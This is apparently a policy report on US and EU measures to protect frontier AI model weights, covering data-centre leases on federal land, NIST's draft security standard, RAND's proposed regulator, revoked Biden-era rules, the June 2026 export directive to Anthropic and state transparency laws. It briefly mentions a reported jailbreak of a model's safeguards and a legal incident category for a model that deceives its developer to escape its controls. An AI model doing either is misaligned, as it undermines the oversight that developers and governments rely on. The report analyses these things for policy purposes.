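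At Savannah River, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's nuclear weapons agency, chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a phased lease. The planned one-gigawatt data centre would run first on natural gas and later on nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). For the Idaho site, the department planned to select a developer by 19 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, but it does not seem to have announced one.

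The Department of Energy received bids for Oak Ridge and turned them down, at least for the time being. Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, reported in August 2026 that the department wanted to focus on completing and signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. Those leases were therefore unfinished, so officials could still add security terms, but they had published none.

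The Oak Ridge papers show most clearly what the department asked of bidders. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) lists "secure and scalable infrastructure" among its aims. It also has sections on banning "entities of concern", disclosing foreign connections, and reviewing risks to research, technology and economic security. These resemble the investor checks in Biden's order, so that condition partly survived in practice. They help keep a hostile state from becoming the landlord or a partner, but they do not make the building harder to break into.

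Federal ownership alone does not make land secure. One of the two Oak Ridge plots lies beside a national laboratory but outside its fence, and a state highway divides it. According to the request, the plot has no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions, so a developer would have had to provide all the protection.

The leases at Portsmouth and Paducah could contain unannounced security terms. If they do not, OpenAI will decide for itself how well to protect its part of the Portsmouth campus, unless another rule applies. Section 1513 of the defence act might apply, but only if the Defense Department acquired a system kept at Portsmouth.

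This is more serious because developers are designing these campuses in the same years that the SL5 task force wants labs to commit to shielding, network layout and secure chips. OpenAI can replace the chips many times during a 20-year lease, but rebuilding the halls around them will be much harder.

### The call for high-security data centres

On the day that Trump revoked Biden's order, the White House released the AI Action Plan, which calls for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use. Under the plan, defence and intelligence officials would work with NIST and CAISI to create technical standards for these data centres. The plan also encourages agencies to adopt classified computing for AI. The administration thus still wanted secure data centres for the government's own work, but it did not make security a condition for the private projects on federal land.

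IAPS, which also published Rosen and Covino's memo, found no security standard made specifically for AI data centres when it drew on 21 experts for its report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. The report recommends starting with current best practice and adding levels until the standard covers attacks by sophisticated states. Governments could then refer to the standard in contracts and export rules, and companies could use it to convince insurers and customers that their sites are secure. In May 2026, ten months after the plan, Rosen and Covino were still asking the White House to speed up work on the standards.

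Guo and Tomlinson (2026) wrote a first draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which NIST and CAISI jointly published in July. They cite the Action Plan's request and compare AI data centres with the scientific supercomputers for which NIST already has security guidance. They divide a data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and list the threats to each, including model theft and poisoned training data. For some high-security sites, they suggest limiting how fast data can enter and leave, which is close to what RAND and the SL5 task force recommend.

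The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort, so it omits most of what a developer has to settle before construction. It is also voluntary for companies, and NIST's standards do not apply to national security systems without special approval. The Action Plan called for standards for military and intelligence use, so another body would have to adopt the final version before it could be used for that purpose.

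NIST took comments until 25 September and seems not to have published a final version by early December. The law firm Wiley says in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that the document could eventually influence federal procurement requirements.

US officials had begun work on a security standard for AI data centres. A workshop agenda from NIST (2026) lists a talk by Bennett Tomlinson of CAISI on a framework for the standard. In the same session, Thiergart spoke about the SL5 draft and Jair Aguirre of RAND about a standard for SL3. This is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between documents, because Thiergart and Aguirre were presenting their own proposals to the officials drafting the standard. It does not show that the officials will accept them.

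No pilot of a small secure site for running finished models is publicly known. Nevo had asked for such sites, and Rosen and Covino repeated the idea in 2026 as a way to find out what advanced security would cost. The main objection to SL5 is that it would slow labs down, and without a pilot nobody can say with much confidence by how much. An intelligence agency could be running a classified pilot, but the labs and builders planning the next data centres could learn little from it unless the agency shared the results.

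### Scores for December 2026

Biden's lease conditions would have counted as a government programme under the rule for contracts, but they now count as withdrawn. The checks on foreign ties do not change that score because they limit who may lease the land and do not cover how the tenant protects its model weights.

| Recommendation | Score | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal sites for AI data centres | Government programme | Developers chosen for Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River; the programme aims at speed and power supply, not security |
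| Security conditions attached to those sites | Withdrawn | Order 14141's conditions ended in July 2025 before they bound any company; any terms in the new leases are not public |
| Technical standard for high-security AI data centres | Proposed only | NIST's draft of July 2026 covers the computing environment and leaves out the building, supply chain and staff |
| Pilot or full-scale site built to SL5 | None found | The Action Plan calls for high-security data centres in general; a classified project would not be visible |

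## Attempts at a federal duty to protect model weights

The United States had no general duty to protect model weights in December 2026. Such a duty would cover every lab that trains a sufficiently powerful model, including labs that sell nothing to the government and build on their own land, which the terms of leases and defence contracts would not cover. The Biden administration had made two narrower rules involving weights, one on reporting and one on exports, but the Trump administration dropped both.

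### RAND's design for enforced standards

The most complete published design for such a duty is SAFE-AI, by Mitch and colleagues. Under it, Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator, and a five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee its major decisions. The board would sort models into tiers by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The thresholds below are the researchers' illustrations.

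| Tier | Operations used in training | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1, high risk | More than 10²⁶ | A security plan that covers attacks by states, regular audits, government break-in tests, continuous reporting |
| 2, medium risk | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | A security plan for the baseline standards, yearly audits |
| 3, low risk | Fewer than 10²³ | Registration, baseline standards, self-certification |

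The baseline standards would specify which controls labs must install and how, and could roughly match SL3. For defense against attacks by states, the regulator would set the required outcome and let each lab choose how to achieve it. For example, a standard might require a lab to prevent sophisticated state hackers from accessing, stealing or altering its weights.

A standard of this kind doesn't go out of date when attackers change their methods, but it is harder to check, because an inspector can see whether a lab has installed a lock but not whether a foreign intelligence service could get past it. The government's break-in tests are meant to help with this by having NSA or CISA specialists attack the lab's systems and report what they find to the regulator. If they failed to get in, that would be evidence that the lab could stop similarly skilled attackers who had the same amount of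 time.

The result-based standards aim for SL3 to SL4, so even a Tier 1 lab would not have to reach SL5. The top level of the researchers' proposed authorisation for government suppliers is equivalent to SL5 and would apply to models that handle secret intelligence.

Labs would have to report serious incidents, such as unauthorised access or stolen data, within 72 hours of discovering them. Every quarter, they would also have to report less serious events, including failed intrusions, and how quickly they had detected and responded to them. Employees could report violations to the regulator confidentially.

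Mitch and colleagues had good reason to include outside checks. The Defense Department once let its contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Auditors who examined a sample in 2019 found contractors without multifactor authentication and with poor protection for sensitive information. Health regulators also found widespread violations once they stopped relying on self-assessment.

A lab that failed an audit would first get a corrective plan, with perhaps 30 days to fix critical failures and 90 days for moderate ones. Fines would follow if it missed the deadline:

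| Violation | Example | Illustrative fine |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Late incident report | $100,000 to $500,000 per infraction |
| Significant | Repeated failure to install core controls | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Systemic failure or wilful negligence | From $10 million, plus a daily penalty of, for instance, $5 million until the lab fixes the problem |

Total fines could not exceed a fixed share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent. A lab with revenue of $10 billion would pay at most $200 million. If the fine started at $10 million and grew by $5 million a day, the lab would reach the limit in 38 days, and further delay would add no more fines. The regulator's power to halt training or deployment could be a stronger threat to a rich lab than the fines.

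Training computation is a convenient basis for thresholds because a lab can estimate it before training the model. The researchers use it as an imperfect stand-in for a model's abilities. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so a model worth stealing could fall into a lower tier unless the board kept adjusting the thresholds.

### Executive Order 14110

The 10²⁶ threshold had already appeared in *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to require ongoing reports to the government from developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are large, broadly trained models that could seriously endanger security, for example by helping people make biological weapons or carry out powerful cyberattacks.

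Developers had to report who owned and possessed the weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. They also had to describe their training activities, including how they protected the training process against "sophisticated threats", and share the results of safety tests. The order did not require any particular level of protection, so a lab with weak defences could comply by describing them accurately.

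Officials could not easily tell in advance which models would be dangerous, so the order set a provisional test. Until the department defined its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days, but real training runs take longer because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum.

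The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. One of these is the power to collect information from companies, which the Commerce Department regularly uses to survey industries that the armed forces depend on. This power is a much stronger basis for requiring labs to report how they protect their weights than for requiring specific protections, which may be why the order required only reporting.

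The Biden White House said in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun using the Defense Production Act to compel reports from AI labs. To make the arrangement permanent, the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports. BIS had not finalized the regulation when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and it did not do so afterwards. The act did not change, so a later president could try to seek the same reports from labs without a new law.

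### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its second measure, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule mainly concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also added a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, meaning models whose developers have not published the weights. It again used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and it did not cover published weights, since anyone could already download them.

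Under the rule, a lab would generally need a licence to send controlled weights abroad. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes three groups of countries. A lab needed no licence for the closest partners, could expect approval for a middle group, and could expect refusal for countries such as China.

The rule was also meant to make foreign data centres safer. It set security requirements for storing advanced AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Biden White House said the rule's security standards would also protect closed weights, so that labs could store and use them around the world without adversaries gaining access. To serve customers from a data centre in the Persian Gulf, for instance, a lab has to put a copy of its weights there.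 The rule's export conditions addressed Aschenbrenner's worry that someone might seize or steal such a copy.

Export law could not do the same for weights kept in the United States. A lab could leave its best model on a poorly defended server in California without breaking the rule, because it would not have exported anything. This is a large gap, since hackers abroad can break into that server.

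The rule took effect immediately, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

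The announcement did not itself repeal the Diffusion Rule, however. On 26 February 2026 BIS sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of the framework, then withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, answered a question from Senator Elizabeth Warren. It found that the blanket instruction not to enforce was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it, partly because the government has five years to pursue violations.

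BIS planned to complete the formal rescission by the end of September 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier. The date hardly matters for a lab deciding how to protect its weights, because the government had said since May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and had not put any replacement for the weight control into effect by mid-2026.

### The directive to Anthropic in June 2026

The Commerce Department used export law again on 12 June 2026, when it issued an order requiring a licence for foreign access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models in response. The order was the most forceful federal action against a frontier lab up to that point, but it did not impose a security requirement.

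The directive concerned who could use the models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, discusses it as a restriction on access that governments justify on national security grounds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Published accounts of the letter mention no requirement for Anthropic to store its weights more securely, vet its staff or report break-ins.

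Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood that the letter was prompted by officials' belief that they knew of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Whatever its size, the danger came from customers using the model, and better protection of the weights would not have removed it.

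The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that officials have often used such letters to restrict chip exports to China, but never so broadly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, although the letter covered foreigners from every country.

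Lawyers doubted that these grounds were enough, because using a model is different from receiving its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown also cites a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Congress would have little reason to consider the bill if BIS already had that power.

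The department's best reply is that a customer can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access can amount to a transfer. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But the essay accepts that giving someone direct access to weights probably does count as releasing technology. An order limited to foreign employees who handle weights would therefore have had a firmer legal footing, and it would have affected far fewer people.

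A customer sued on 23 June. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. It had also committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards", according to the 26 June letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Neither description mentions weights, and the letter gave no details of the protocols and standards.

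Kessler later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). The government could thus stop a lab from selling its best models within hours, but it used that power to settle a dispute with one company and set no lasting rule. RUSI warns that without a common standard, each lab has to negotiate alone and with little leverage. Other labs also cannot learn from a private settlement what the government expects of them.

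### Does Executive Order 14409 prohibit mandatory licensing?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the letter to Anthropic, does not ban mandatory licences for AI models, although some accounts treat it as a ban. Section 3 sets up a voluntary framework for early government access, and section 3(c) states that "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for compulsory licences. They can still use any other legal powers they have, and section 5 states that the order does not impair the authority that the law gives to agencies.

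The June letter imposed a licence requirement based on export law. Its legality was doubtful, but not because of section 3(c).

The clause would also be a poor argument against a duty to protect weights. It concerns permission to develop, publish, release or distribute a model, and a law could require good security without making labs ask for permission. An executive order also cannot stop Congress from passing such a law. But the order's opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and a president who holds that view is unlikely to ask Congress for RAND's regulator.

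### What was before Congress

Congress had considered such a duty before. In April 2024 four senators led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, published a framework under which developers of the most powerful models would meet cybersecurity standards to prevent leaks and theft. A bill followed in December 2024, too late for that Congress to act on it, and lapsed in early January 2025.

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, took a different approach to weight theft. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 18 June, would protect companies from antitrust claims when they share information or help each other to reduce certain AI risks. The listed risks include theft by a hostile state, unauthorised copying of weights and distillation. For example, two labs could share what they know about a hacking group that had attacked both, or one could lend the other its security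 engineers.

Companies could also agree to delay a model's training or release if they first notified the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission. They would still have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and only for security purposes, and the exemption for sharing information would not cover price-fixing or dividing up a market. A company that received information would need internal controls to ensure it was used only for security purposes.

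The amendment would place no legal obligations on labs, so they would not have to protect model weights or disclose their protections publicly. It would mainly help with cooperation, including the exchange of findings about distillers that the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended in September. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

In its June statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute set out a fair and transparent process. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic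 conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main frontier AI bill already before Congress. The reported disagreement was over who may evaluate models, when the government may stop a release and which state laws would remain in force. It is unclear whether either text would require labs to protect their weights or disclose how they do so, and neither seems to have become law by December. Unlike the bill, the draft is a company's and would become a government proposal only if a member of Congress introduced it.

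### Scores for December 2026

This report scores reporting, exports and a general duty separately because the two withdrawn measures never required labs to protect weights inside the United States. It scores the general duty as "proposed only" because of the 2024 Senate effort, which lapsed. A score of "none found" would wrongly suggest that Congress had never considered the idea. The June directive does not affect any score because it restricted access to models.

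| Recommendation | Score | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report to the government on how labs protect weights | Withdrawn | Executive Order 14110 required reports but no level of security; revoked in January 2025 before BIS finished its regulation |
| Security conditions on weights sent abroad | Withdrawn | The Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply; its text was still on the books in mid-2026 |
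| General duty to protect weights, with inspections and fines | Proposed only | The 2024 Senate proposal lapsed; Latta's amendment contains no such duty, and the contents of the main 2026 bill are unclear on this point |

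## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

A 2024 proposal in Congress for a duty to protect model weights lapsed. California's legislature passed a bill imposing such a duty that year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that require large labs to publish how they secure their weights, but no state requires a particular level of security. If a foreign intelligence service copied a lab's weights, none of these laws would require the lab to report the theft unless someone died or was hurt.

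### The duty that California's governor vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some fine-tuned versions of them. Before training began, a developer would have needed "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access and misuse. These would have had to suit the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

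An advanced persistent threat is a skilled and well-funded attacker who gets into an organisation's computers by hacking, physical entry or deception, and stays there to steal information or do damage. Foreign intelligence services fit this description, so the duty covered the attackers that RAND places at SL4 and SL5.

The bill did not name a security level, so someone would have had to decide what was "reasonable" for a company facing a hostile state. A lab could have argued that no company can keep out the most capable states. But the bill would also have required an independent auditor to examine each developer's compliance every year from 2026, and allowed the attorney general to demand the unredacted security protocol.

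Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A theft of model weights would have counted as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

*A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, an online critique published while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, called the clause on sophisticated attackers the bill's biggest flaw. It also warned that the bill would give an advantage to Chinese companies, which work without such controls. However, it quoted the duty without the word "reasonable", which appears in the archived text and would have meant that labs did not have to guarantee a perfect defence.

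Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 for other reasons. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also thought it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on more evidence.

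In his message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom did not mention theft or the bill's cybersecurity duty, and he rejected the view that California has no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. The veto blocked the duty along with the rest of the bill. Senator Wiener replied in a statement that the industry's voluntary commitments were unenforceable and that companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

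### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out their recommendations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee called the bill a "light-touch approach" built on transparency and noted that it did not set standards for the labs' safety plans. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

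The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the obligations fall only on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a model worth stealing without having to publish anything about how it protects the weights.

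A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's cybersecurity practices for securing unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law does not define "unreleased", but the word seems to include the weights of a model that customers already use online, because the lab keeps those weights to itself.

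A lab with poor security can meet a duty to disclose by describing its security accurately, but it has to improve that security to meet a duty to protect. Anthropic's admission in August 2026 that its safeguards could not handle some state attackers is the kind of statement that would satisfy a law requiring only disclosure.

SB 53 goes a little further than disclosure, because a large developer must also "implement" and "comply with" the framework it publishes. The developer still decides how much protection the framework requires. If a lab's framework requires two people to approve any transfer of weights out of a secure network, the lab breaks the law by letting one engineer do it alone, even if nobody steals anything. The same transfer would be legal if the framework didn't mention a second person.

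A cautious company has a reason to promise little, since it could be fined for breaking any specific commitment it makes. A lab can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Customers, investors and journalists may object, and their pressure is the main thing that could lead labs to make stronger commitments.

California's law could become more demanding if federal agencies finish their own standards. A lab's framework must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. If NIST completes its standard for AI data centres, for example, a large lab would have to address it in its framework. The lab could explain that it had chosen to follow very little of the standard, but any part it promised to follow would become enforceable in California.

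Outsiders may not learn much from the published version. A lab may remove details to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity or national security, if it describes what kind of information it removed and why. This is reasonable because a full account of a lab's defences would help an attacker. But SB 53 does not give the attorney general the right to see the unredacted text on request, as SB 1047 would have. It requires only that the lab keep that text for five years.

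The legislature acknowledged that the major labs were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them gave enough information. SB 53 makes the frameworks compulsory and enforceable but does not require a common scale such as RAND's, so they are still hard to compare.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a lab with annual revenue of $10 billion, that is 0.01 percent of revenue, whereas Mitch and colleagues suggested capping a lab's total federal fines at about 2 percent. Fines for repeated violations could add up, and a lawsuit would embarrass a company that markets itself as trustworthy, but the fine alone would rarely justify expensive security work.

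### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. It would have required labs to adopt safety and security protocols and give copies to the authorities before releasing a model, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. In early 2026, before the act took effect, the state replaced its text with one that closely follows California's law.

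The final version, the New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*, uses the same thresholds for computation and revenue. It requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the security of unreleased weights, whereas California asks only how the developer "approaches" it. An earlier draft of SB 53 had asked for "specific detail", but California dropped that wording. New York's wording gives the state's attorney general a better argument against a framework with only one vague sentence on weights, but it does not make the weights safer if a lab thoroughly describes weak practices.

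The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It also creates a lab-funded office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office may add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, under a clause that also appears in the companion bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. According to Capitol News Illinois, he said that Congress and the president should have passed such a law but had been unwilling to. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) found that Illinois had largely modelled its act on the California and New York laws, apart from its requirement for independent audits.

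The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and may read the unredacted framework. The developer then publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

An auditor could therefore discover that a lab had promised two-person approval for moving weights but had not enforced it. An outside audit avoids the weakness of self-assessment that Mitch and colleagues found in other industries. But the audit tests compliance with the act, which sets no security level. A lab could pass with defences that would not stop a foreign intelligence service, as long as they matched the lab's published description.

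| Subject | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Must publish a framework | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Content on weights | How the lab approaches securing unreleased weights | How it handles this, in detail | As in California |
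| Security level required | None; the lab must follow its own framework | The same | The same |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms the Illinois penalties. An earlier version of the bill, also published by the Illinois General Assembly, applies them to a lab that skips its audit or ignores its own framework. All three laws could lose force if federal attempts to override state AI laws succeed.

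### A theft in which nobody is hurt

Suppose that in March 2027 a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an unreleased model. The lab has $10 billion in revenue, trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and has staff working on it in California, New York and Illinois. Its security team discovers the theft the next day. Nobody has been injured, and the thieves have not yet used the copy.

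None of the three laws would require a lab to report a theft of its model weights that harmed no one. Each law requires labs to report "critical safety incidents" and defines them in the same four ways. Only one of those definitions mentions weights, and it covers unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration (copying out) only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

The other definitions do not cover the theft either. One applies when a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, which did not happen here. Another applies when a lab's loss of control over a model causes death or injury.

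The remaining definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which can include more than $1 billion of damage to tangible or intangible property. The damage must come from an incident in which the model does something such as help create a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack without human supervision. Theft alone therefore does not meet the definition, even though the stolen model might well be worth more than $1 billion.

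Now suppose that in May someone uses the stolen copy to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. If the lab learns that its model was involved, the theft probably becomes reportable:

| State | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after the lab discovers the incident |
| New York | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the lab determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred |
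| Illinois | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the attorney general | 72 hours after the lab has facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |

Each state also sets a 24-hour deadline for telling an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's version. The deadline does not help in March, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

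By May the lab would have known about the theft for two months. A warning in March could have given officials time to look for the thieves, alert other labs and prepare hospitals for attacks. A report might also never follow, since an attacker running a stolen model on private computers has no reason to reveal which model it is.

California's legislature considered a broader rule. The version of SB 53 that the Assembly committee analysed in July 2025 counted any unauthorised access to a model's weights, or any copying of them, as a critical safety incident, so the lab in the example would have had to tell the attorney general within 15 days. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that the definition had come to depend on the result, and under the final law the access or copying must result in death or bodily injury. New York and Illinois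 copied this condition. SB 1047 would probably have covered the March theft too, if the model was capable enough that a hostile state's possession of it clearly raised the risk of a critical harm.

Legislators could have excluded trivial access from the July wording and still required a report whenever someone copied the weights out of the lab. The July wording was arguably too broad, since "unauthorized access" could include an employee who opened the wrong folder, and a state office flooded with such reports might miss the serious ones. An emergency services office is also an odd place to report foreign espionage, which the FBI is better equipped to investigate. But the states may pass reports on to the federal government, so a state office could at least have alerted the right agency.

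The March theft could still become known in other ways. If the lab had promised in its framework to notify the government of any theft of weights, it would have to keep that promise in California and New York, and from 2028 in Illinois. If the thieves got in because the lab had neglected a control described in its framework, the attorneys general of California and New York could seek a penalty, assuming they learned of it.

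State officials might hear about a weight theft from an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. For this purpose, the act defines a critical safety incident more broadly, so a weight theft also counts if it results in damage to or loss of property. The broader definition helps determine which employees are protected but does not require the lab to report. Illinois also protects such employees, while New York's act has no comparable section.

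New York's new office could perhaps close the gap with a regulation, since it has the power to require additional information that would improve safety and transparency. That power is broad enough to make the attempt plausible, but a lab would probably object that the legislature deliberately limited reports of weight theft to cases of death or injury, and a court might agree.

### Enforcement and the first official reports

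California's law had been in force for about eleven months by early December 2026. The first official figures on it were due on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services was due to send the legislature an anonymised summary of the incidents it had reviewed on that date, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The attorney general's first summary of reports from employees was due the same day. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so researchers and journalists will depend heavily on these summaries.

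A summary that listed no weight thefts would be weak evidence that none had happened, because a lab could have lost its best model to a foreign government without having to report it. The employees' reports may reveal more about security, since employees can report a broken promise before it leads to an injury.

New York's office must publish its first yearly report in 2028 and Illinois's agency in 2029. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), as it appears in the state's legal code, still carried a note that it would take effect on 1 January 2027.

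### Scores for December 2026

Disclosure counts as a "binding duty" because attorneys general can sue a lab that publishes nothing. A lab's duty to follow its own framework also counts as a "binding duty", but it has a separate row because the lab chooses what to promise. A duty to meet an outside standard counts as "proposed only" rather than "withdrawn" because SB 1047 never became law.

| Recommendation | Score | Fit |
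|---|---|---|
| Publish how the lab secures its weights | Binding duty in California; from 1 January 2027 in New York and 1 January 2028 in Illinois | Large developers only; they may redact sensitive details |
| Follow the published security practices | Binding duty, with the same dates | The lab sets the level and can lower it; only Illinois requires an outside audit |
| Protect weights to a standard set by law | Proposed only | SB 1047 required reasonable protection, including against sophisticated attackers; vetoed in September 2024 |
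| Report thefts of weights | Binding duty in California; from 1 January 2027 in New York and Illinois | Only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, which excludes most espionage |

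## The European Union's binding cybersecurity duty

A company that offers one of the most capable AI models in the European Union must protect it against theft. Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under the American state laws, a lab with poor security can comply by promising little and keeping its promises, but in the EU it would still have to show that its protection was adequate.

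The Act does not specify how capable an attacker labs must keep out. A voluntary Code of Practice adds many details but leaves most of that decision to the labs.

### Which models the duty covers

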